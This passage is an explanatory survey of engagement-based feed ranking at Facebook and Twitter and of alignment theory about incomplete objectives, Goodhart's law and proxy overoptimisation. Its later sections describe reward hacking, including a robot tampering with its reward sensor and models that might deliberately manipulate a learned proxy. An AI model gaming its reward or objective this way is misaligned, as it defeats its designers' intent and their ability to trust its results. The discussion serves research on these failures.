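Facebook's history is similar. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the feed first favoured news from friends, such as a new photo. In the early 2010s the company turned to likes and clicks, which produced a lot of clickbait. It then promoted professional news organisations. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would put more weight on "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

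The details of Facebook's point system became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Wall Street Journal reported that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a "significant" comment or a reshare with text 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

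In this invented example, Facebook's models predict how 1,000 people would respond to each of two posts. The first is a photo of a neighbour's new baby, and the second blames a political party for closing a school.

| Interaction | Points in 2018 | Baby photo | School post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 20 |
| Love reaction | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 2 | 10 |
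| Significant comment | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total score** | | **320** | **580** |

The school post ranks first, although the baby photo gets six times as many likes. Most of the school post's score comes from its 12 comments, which are worth 360 points whether the commenters are consoling or insulting each other.

Facebook staff put together the first version of the points system in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 described by CNN. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's own data to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. By then, reactions already counted for more than likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that the feed used emoji reactions as a signal to push more emotional and provocative posts, and The Washington Post dates the five-to-one weighting to 2017.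 Nieman Lab (2021) explains that people had been talking to each other less on Facebook, and that the company took an emoji as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like would suggest.

A strong reaction to a post is not always a positive one. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. People who did so helped those posts reach more people.

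### What Facebook's staff reported

One employee warned early on that the extra weight could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic language and low-quality news, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The Wall Street Journal quoted other internal research that found false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts.

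Publishers and politicians also adapted. Facebook's researchers reported that a Polish political party's posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and that its staff attributed the change to the new algorithm. This is the distortion Campbell described, and it harms even people who never look at the feed, because the party's supporters and opponents then argue about what it posted.

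Facebook reduced the weights in steps. In 2018 it cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four. The next year staff proposed lowering the weight of all the emoji reactions, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. It later cut them to one and a half likes each. It then set the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes, because users did not like getting angry reactions on their posts, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not drop, according to an internal document found by The Washington Post's reporters.

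In the invented example, the last set of weights gives the baby photo 260 points and the school post 430, so the school post still ranks higher. The order would change only if a significant comment were worth about 11 points or less. Press coverage focused on the angry emoji, but the comments may have mattered more.

Some commentators thought the coverage of the emoji was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the extra weight applied to all the new emojis, not just anger. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so most of the extra points went to posts that people loved. Both points are correct, and they make it unlikely that Facebook set out to reward anger. But the weights could still lift a minority of very angry posts above milder ones, and those were the posts that worried the company's data scientists.

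Facebook told CNN that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", since it had already counted likes, comments and shares. It also said it had done significant research and tested several versions before the launch. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Canal Meio that the goal was to improve people's experience.

### The feed experiments of 2020

Facebook's documents describe what spread on the site but contain much less about whether it changed anyone's politics. The best evidence on that comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the November 2020 US election. They published the first results in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

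In an experiment with more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users, researchers showed a random group the newest posts first for three months, while everyone else kept the usual ranking. People with the newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw much less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how polarised they were or in their opinions on political issues.

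Two more experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, had similar results. Removing reshared posts from the feed sharply reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. It also reduced how much they knew about the news, but did not detectably change their opinions. Cutting posts from like-minded friends and pages by about a third had no measurable effect on political attitudes either.

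These results count against the idea that a ranking formula polarises people within a few months. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. His claim goes further than the experiments can support. The researchers changed the feeds of individual users while everybody else's stayed the same, so the Polish party and its counterparts elsewhere had no reason to post differently. An effect that works through what politicians and publishers choose to post would not appear in a comparison between users. The participants had also been on Facebook for years.

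Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking shown to the comparison group filtered out more misinformation than it normally did. That could explain why the newest-first feed looked worse on untrustworthy sources. The criticism matters less for the findings on attitudes, though a more typical ranking might have produced a larger difference.

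A comment published by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that the results are mixed because changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while reducing the hostility in what they see can have a measurable effect. A later experiment on Twitter found such an effect from reducing hostility.

### Courts and regulators

Recent legal cases have been about attention and harm to children rather than politics. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman called Kaley. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. Jurors awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. TikTok and Snap,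 also originally defendants, had settled.

The judge refused in June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, repeating that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

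American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. The companies objected repeatedly when the argument came close to content. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it doesn't decide whether a company may rank posts by predicted engagement. Her lawyers also argued that the companies had made the features addictive on purpose. If so, the features did what the companies intended, and this was not outer misalignment in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

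Legislators and regulators have dealt more directly with ranking. A California law restricts feeds that use a child's personal data to choose posts unless a parent agrees, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it while an industry challenge continued. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommendation systems create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, citing its recommendation system, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

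## Twitter and the attempt to measure what users value

Facebook's staff chose the points for each kind of reaction by hand, and YouTube trained a model to predict how viewers would answer a survey. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), working with Twitter, tried to infer what users valued from everything they did with a post, without deciding in advance how much a click or a reply should count. They point out that people reply to posts that anger them, click on posts to find out what they are, and watch videos they would rather have resisted. Hand-picked weights also go out of date. Once Twitter started playing videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user valued it.

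Milli was an intern at Twitter at the time, Belli worked there and Hardt was a paid consultant, so they could use data on millions of users.

### Value as a hidden variable

They treated value as a construct, in the sense that Jacobs and Wallach had brought into computing from the social sciences. A variable $V$ equals 1 if a user values an item and 0 if not. Nobody can observe $V$, so the aim is to estimate

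$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{behaviours})$$

and to rank items by that probability instead of by a weighted sum of clicks and replies.

The estimate requires a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the chance of the second. The paper's network describes the notifications that Twitter sends to suggest tweets. A user must click on a notification in the app or open it from the phone's home screen before they can favourite the tweet, retweet it, reply to it, follow a link or linger over it, and the arrows record these dependencies. $V$ has an arrow to every behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many other reasons.

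The diagram does not determine what $V$ means, so the researchers needed an *anchor*, one behaviour whose relation to value they were willing to assume. Favourites were a poor choice because people also use them to bookmark tweets or end conversations. The researchers instead chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

Suppose Twitter sends a million notifications, users value half of them, and they press the button on 2,000. Under the anchor assumption, all the presses fall on the 500,000 unvalued notifications, a rate of 0.4%. If users press the button on four of 10,000 notifications that led to a retweet, the same rate implies that 1,000 of those were unvalued and that users valued the other 9,000, or 90%.

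The same calculation can go badly wrong for clicks. If users clicked on 100,000 notifications and pressed the button on 600 of those, the calculation gives 150,000 unvalued notifications, more than the total number clicked. People often click to see what a tweet is before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they press the button more often after a click than the calculation assumes.

Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem when they estimated the probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. Their simplest model treated the behaviours as unrelated except through value, and almost all its estimates were negative. A better model included which behaviours require others, but most behaviours still seemed to lower the probability from the 50% they had assumed at the start. The estimates became plausible only when they also let clicking and opening directly affect use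 of the button. The table gives the estimates.

| Behaviour | Without arrows to the button | With arrows to the button |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the home screen | 44.2% | 68.5% |
| Watched the video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Followed the link | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |
| Lingered for over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

In the final model, the same behavior could also count differently depending on context, which a fixed set of weights does not allow. The probability was 90.6% for a long stay in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 64.1% for a long stay after a click inside the app, where the person already was.

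These numbers depend on a strong assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm picked. The researchers compared the two groups under this assumption to estimate how often people click on notifications they value, which they needed to separate the effect of clicking from the effect of value. If the algorithm's picks attracted more clicks for some other reason, the model would wrongly attribute those clicks to value. The researchers acknowledge this and call the method a heuristic that needs care.

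They also checked only whether the estimates looked sensible, for instance whether a favourite counted for more than a click. They mention that the estimates could be compared with survey answers, but they did not do this. They left out engagement figures because the measure is supposed to capture something other than engagement, so engagement can't be used to judge it.

The anchor also has a weakness, because the button records dissatisfaction only when people press it. The model counts someone who replies angrily without pressing the button as satisfied, which may partly explain why a reply scores 93.2%.

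### The reflective user and the impulsive one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain in theory why users' behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would move the bowl out of reach.

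Their user has a reflective side, whose preferences they treat as the real ones, and an impulsive side. Four quantities describe a session:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the person would have gained by spending that time on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

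The average session length and the user's average welfare are then

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{welfare} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted to see, each of which adds $v - W$ to their welfare. The second covers the items they went on to see on impulse, each of which subtracts $W$. If their welfare would be negative, the person does not open the app.

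Here are five invented feeds, with $W$ set to 1.

| Feed | Value per item | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish, and better | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose the company tests the next two feeds against the original. Sessions grow from five items to eight in both tests, but users of one feed are better off and users of the other have lost more than half their welfare. The company can't tell from session length which feed helped its users.

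If the company keeps making the original feed more moreish, the user's sessions lengthen to ten items while their welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, so the company would see session length improve steadily until a heavy user suddenly quit.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because catchy items may also be better ones, as in the fourth feed. The fifth feed is worse than the original even though impulse plays no part in it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

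Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does nearly as well as maximising welfare if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If surveyed users say they meant to see five items but saw eight, a company could use the difference to estimate how much of their use is impulsive. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against just minimising that difference, because it is also zero for someone who never visits.

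The paper has no data on real users. It assumes that what people see does not change their tastes or habits, and it also assumes which side of a person counts. The argument is still useful because the imagined company's interests do not conflict with those of its users. Its feed would be outer misaligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense purely because the company misreads behaviour.

### Auditing Twitter's feed

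Milli then led a test of Twitter's main feed with funding from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group. Milli, Carroll and colleagues published the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), after posting a preprint with the same title in 2023.

In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm was about to show them and covered the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author seemed to express, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported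 whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about left and right. Many took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sets of answers.

The chronological feed controlled for whom people chose to follow. If someone's feed is angry only because they follow angry people, the newest tweets from those accounts will be angry too. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, calculated across users' chronological feeds.

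| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers want tweets like these | +0.06 |
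| Readers want tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If feeds follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations means the average ranked feed expressed more anger than about 68% of the chronological ones. Each feed's score is an average over about ten tweets, and single tweets vary much more, so someone comparing one tweet from each feed would often notice no difference.

The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms keep people coming back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including anxiety and sadness. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political tweets less than the newest political tweets.

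GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets' text showed a similar pattern, so the results about what the tweets expressed do not depend only on readers' biases. But the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's American users overall. The audit also took brief snapshots, and people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so the chronological feed is partly a product of the ranking and the audit may understate the algorithm's influence.

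### Replies on X

A newer study of the site, now called X, suggests where part of the mismatch comes from. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed, and the researchers worked out which of those posts the algorithm had promoted.

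People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues then compared people's stated values with what they did with posts. Favourites and reposts were in line with those values in both parties. Replies were almost unrelated to them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Someone who argues with posts they dislike would therefore be shown more of them, which would lead to more replies.

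This loop is a plausible explanation, but the study only observed people, and Epstein and colleagues say it needs to be tested in an experiment. The evidence on replies is also limited. The study had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, which would include about 65 replies if the reported 6.8% share for replies applies to that total. Still, the finding fits poorly with the 2021 model of notifications, in which a reply was strong evidence that a person valued a tweet.

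### Ranking by stated preference

The audit also tested another target. Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The new feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

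The drawback is that the new feed reduced hostility unevenly. It showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. When asked what they want, people seem to want less criticism of their own side. Participants' opinions of their opponents were not significantly better after reading the new feed than after reading Twitter's ranking.

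With only three possible scores, many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties by whether a tweet was hostile instead of at random, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. They also cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference *reduced* how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own side in politics may be a more deliberate choice than favouring one's own race or religion.

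The new feed drew on a small pool of tweets. On average, about two tweets appeared in both original feeds, so a typical participant had rated about 18 different tweets, and the new feed could leave out only eight of them. Half the pool came from the engagement ranking. A real platform could choose from many more tweets, perhaps including civil ones from the other political side that people would be glad to read.

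Nobody in the audit used the new feed, so the audit does not show how such a ranking would affect people over time. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of like-minded posts that Facebook users saw in 2020. Those users also saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not detectably change. The later Twitter experiment reduced hostility directly and had a measurable effect. Milli and colleagues' tie-breaking rule is a mild version of that intervention.

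### Objections to asking people

Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may give the answers they think researchers want. What someone says they want to see is also only a proxy for their welfare. In the audit, people answered detailed questions about roughly twenty tweets in about half an hour, which is very different from ordinary scrolling. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they must train a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does, and the model's errors affect the ranking.

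Even an accurate measure of what users value may not be a good guide to what a platform should show. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user asking for dieting videos has an eating disorder. They also note that a feed can suit each user and still be bad for society. A feed full of attacks on the opposing political party might be an example, since many of its readers asked for it but the people under attack did not.

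Platforms also need revenue. Stray and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, say that optimising content does not translate directly into revenue in many contexts. Subscription services need people to keep subscribing, and even services that depend on advertising often use a separate system to choose the ads. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention, and that many platforms already use them. But engagement still dominates their rankings.

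The objection is strongest for a company that earns money on every item people view. In the invented example, such a company would earn 60% more than it did from the original feed, whether it switched to the moreish feed or to the one that held people's interest for longer. Its revenue from the two would differ only if users of the moreish feed began to leave. Stray and colleagues say that current recommender systems struggle with long-term outcomes of this kind.

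## The alignment model of an incomplete objective, with a content feed as its example

A hospital that predicted spending more accurately would still have made roughly the same mistakes about who was ill. Alignment researchers worried about a different kind of proxy, which does more damage as a system gets better at maximising it, until the result is worse than leaving the system off. They first described this problem using an imaginary cleaning robot. A few years later, two researchers proved a theorem about it, with a content feed as their example.

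### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. Two come from giving a system the wrong objective. One is *negative side effects*, which happen when the objective leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The other is *reward hacking*, as when a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes.

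Amodei and colleagues gave six reasons to expect reward hacking. Four are technical. A robot sees only part of the office it cleans, complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit, neural networks that judge abstract goals can be fooled, and a capable agent might tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. The other two, Goodhart's law and feedback loops, are closer to the cases from policing and social media. As an example of Goodhart's law, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. As an example of a feedback loop, advertising software shows popular ads in larger type, more people click on them, and the software makes them larger still.

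*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that faulty objectives caused little lasting harm in the systems of 2016, since a company that finds a broken loop in its advertising software can replace the software and lose only some revenue. It suggested that the harm would be worse with agents that act over longer periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy way to get reward won't be inclined to stop. It traced many bad objectives to the same few causes rather than to separate mistakes by individual designers. Its proposed remedies included capping the reward, combining several proxies, and leaving deliberate loopholes as trip wires. It acknowledged that these remedies have limits, for example that a cap does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

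### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant took Goodhart's law apart into four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so it becomes a poor guide to storm damage.
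- *Causal*: acting on the measure changes its relationship with the goal. If a company builds many windmills in one windy place, they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the measure for their own ends. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim it.

The Polish party that posted more attacks after Facebook changed its ranking is an adversarial case, and patrols that alter the next crime records are roughly a causal one. Health spending is harder to place, but it comes closest to a variation that Manheim and Garrabrant mention in passing, in which something unrelated to the goal also affects the measure. Here, that factor is access to care.

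Regressional errors are unavoidable but fairly harmless on their own. Suppose the clicks a post gets equal its value to users plus random noise, and that value and noise follow bell curves of the same width. A post that scores four points above average on clicks then has an expected value only two points above average. Posts with higher scores are still better on average, so harder optimisation makes things worse only if something else goes wrong.

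### Attributes and a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stated the side-effect problem precisely. They worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which also funded the audit of Twitter's feed.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises when any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where the cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

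The person can change the world only through a robot. They can tell it about only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, so they give it a proxy utility $\tilde U$ that depends on those alone. The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Theorem 1 describes what happens to the attributes nobody mentioned. If the robot's changes settle at some final state $s^*$, then

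$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attribute left out of the proxy ended up above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the robot had not finished optimizing. Ending with the omitted attributes at their floors need not be a disaster, because a state with some attributes at their floors can still be good overall.

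Theorem 2 covers when it is a disaster. Pick any level of utility $u$ and consider all the possible states that are at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose that this set is *compact* for every $u$, meaning that it includes its own edges and does not stretch off to infinity. Pushing the world too far in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any $u$, however low, completely optimising any incomplete proxy ends with utility of $u$ or less, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

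To see why, take the state in that set with the highest proxy score, which exists by compactness. Lower an unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. If the floor leaves room for this, the new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set. The robot keeps raising the proxy, so the score must eventually exceed that of every state with utility $u$ or more, and from then on utility stays below $u$.

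Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If one of the sets is not compact, they can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the robot maximises the proxy while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

### The feed

Their example is a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of their four values. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being.

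The table shows one possible path, which always uses the whole budget. The starting numbers and the floor of zero for each attribute are invented.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
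| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A company that watched only the proxy would see improvement in every row, but total utility improves only up to the third. When revenue is low, a small loss of diversity frees enough of the budget for a large gain in revenue. After the third row, the same gain requires a steadily larger loss of diversity, and the last 1% increase in the proxy lowers total utility by about 12%.

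The designers would not have avoided the loss by choosing diversity and well-being instead of the commercial attributes. Utility would have fallen from the start and also ended at 14.1. Putting any three of the four attributes in the proxy is much better, but utility still ends at 17.3, just below where it began.

The example shows a loss, but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2. It doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Because the budget terms are squared, negative well-being uses up budget just as positive well-being does, so a floor below zero would leave the last row unchanged.

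An invented variation shows the theorem at full strength. Let each extra point of an attribute cost twice as much as the one before:

$$2^{s_1} + 2^{s_2} + 2^{s_3} + 2^{s_4} \le 64$$

A balanced feed scores 4 on each of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, so maximising it raises the proxy from 8 to just under 10 and sends diversity and well-being to their floors. If each floor is −10, the total is about −10. If each is −100, the total is about −190.

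How low the floor is therefore matters a great deal. A single feed probably cannot make its users' lives arbitrarily bad, since they can leave, but people who never open the app cannot escape its effects that way. In the original example, if diversity and well-being could not drop below 3, the feed would end at 18.8, better than it started. Enforcing that floor would require measuring both.

### How hard the system optimises

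Theorem 2 concerns a system that keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher. In the table, a company that stopped anywhere between the first row and the fifth would have ended up better off than when it started.

Experiments with language models have found a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimised language models against a proxy, a model trained to predict preferences, and kept a separate "gold" score as a stand-in for what people really wanted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold score as rising at first roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is how far a model has moved from its original behaviour, and then falling past some threshold. The proxy is fitted to a limited number of human comparisons, so the threshold must depend on that number. The 2022 researchers cautioned against extrapolating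 their curves, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately and later ones might be.

Some theorists have worked out which proxies behave like this and which do not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$, and ask what happens to $G$ among items that score above a cutoff $m$ as the cutoff rises. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, then

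$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of the goal and the error and $c$ is their covariance. With $c = 0$ and a goal that varies twice as much as the error, items above a high cutoff have an average value of about two-thirds of the cutoff. Stricter selection keeps helping, although among the selected items the proxy and the goal are almost uncorrelated. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

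The result changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few are enormous. If clicks slightly misjudge most posts but overstate the value of an occasional viral one a thousandfold, the top of the ranking will consist almost entirely of overvalued posts. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, items with large errors also tend to have low value. The average item is worth 1, but with one choice of their parameters, items scoring above 20 are worth about 0.0025 on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly reports that optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

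Majka and El-Mhamdi built the link between large errors and low value into their example, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. A similar link is plausible in a feed, where an insult may draw hundreds of replies because it upsets people. But they point out that nobody observes the goal or the error directly, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

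Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their model, incompetent systems are safe. For example, if an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid does nothing, people go on running the grid as before, and if it acts at random, it causes minor problems at most.

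Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been harmless. They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. Their argument depends on assuming that a very capable system maximising an arbitrary objective would leave the world far worse than one acting at random. They think a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The theorem will not do much to persuade readers who doubt this. It also does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A hospital's risk score, which makes no plans, is well outside its scope.

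### Whether the rest has to suffer

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes compete for one budget, so raising the proxy must eventually lower the others. Real attributes sometimes rise together. YouTube says that watch time went up slightly after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and people used Facebook no less after it stopped counting angry reactions. A company may still face the trade-off once it has used up improvements like these, but the model doesn't show whether real feeds have reached that point.

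*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) gives the trade-off some support with a simulation. Simulated people cooperate with or cheat their contacts. Someone whose contact cheats will want a new one, and the recommender picks it. Engagement is the number of times people change contacts. Of the simple rules that Carvalho tried, recommending cheats produced the most engagement and recommending cooperators the least. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally, but not always, did worse for the simulated society than ones trained to spread cooperation. These results depend heavily on the definition of engagement, which counts only changes of contact.

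The model also considers only proxies that omit some attributes completely, whereas a click carries a little information about almost everything a user values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits this objection to the philosopher Neth (2026) and studies proxies that are nearly right about everything. In one version, the world has a finite number $|X|$ of states, and the agent's values can differ from people's in a fraction $\beta$ of them. If people consider no state perfect, some proxy leads to the worst possible outcome whenever $\beta \ge 1/|X|$, so an error in one state can be enough.

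They illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. The switches have four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The agent's scores for the other three settings agree with people's judgments, but it gives the collision the highest score.

This proves that a nearly perfect proxy can be catastrophic, but not that training would produce one, and collisions are among the first things a railway operator would test for. Checking gets harder as the railway grows, since ten switches have 1,024 settings. However, a proxy can be wrong about more states without being catastrophic when people would be perfectly happy with many states. If 50 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a proxy needs to be wrong about at least 51 to be catastrophic.

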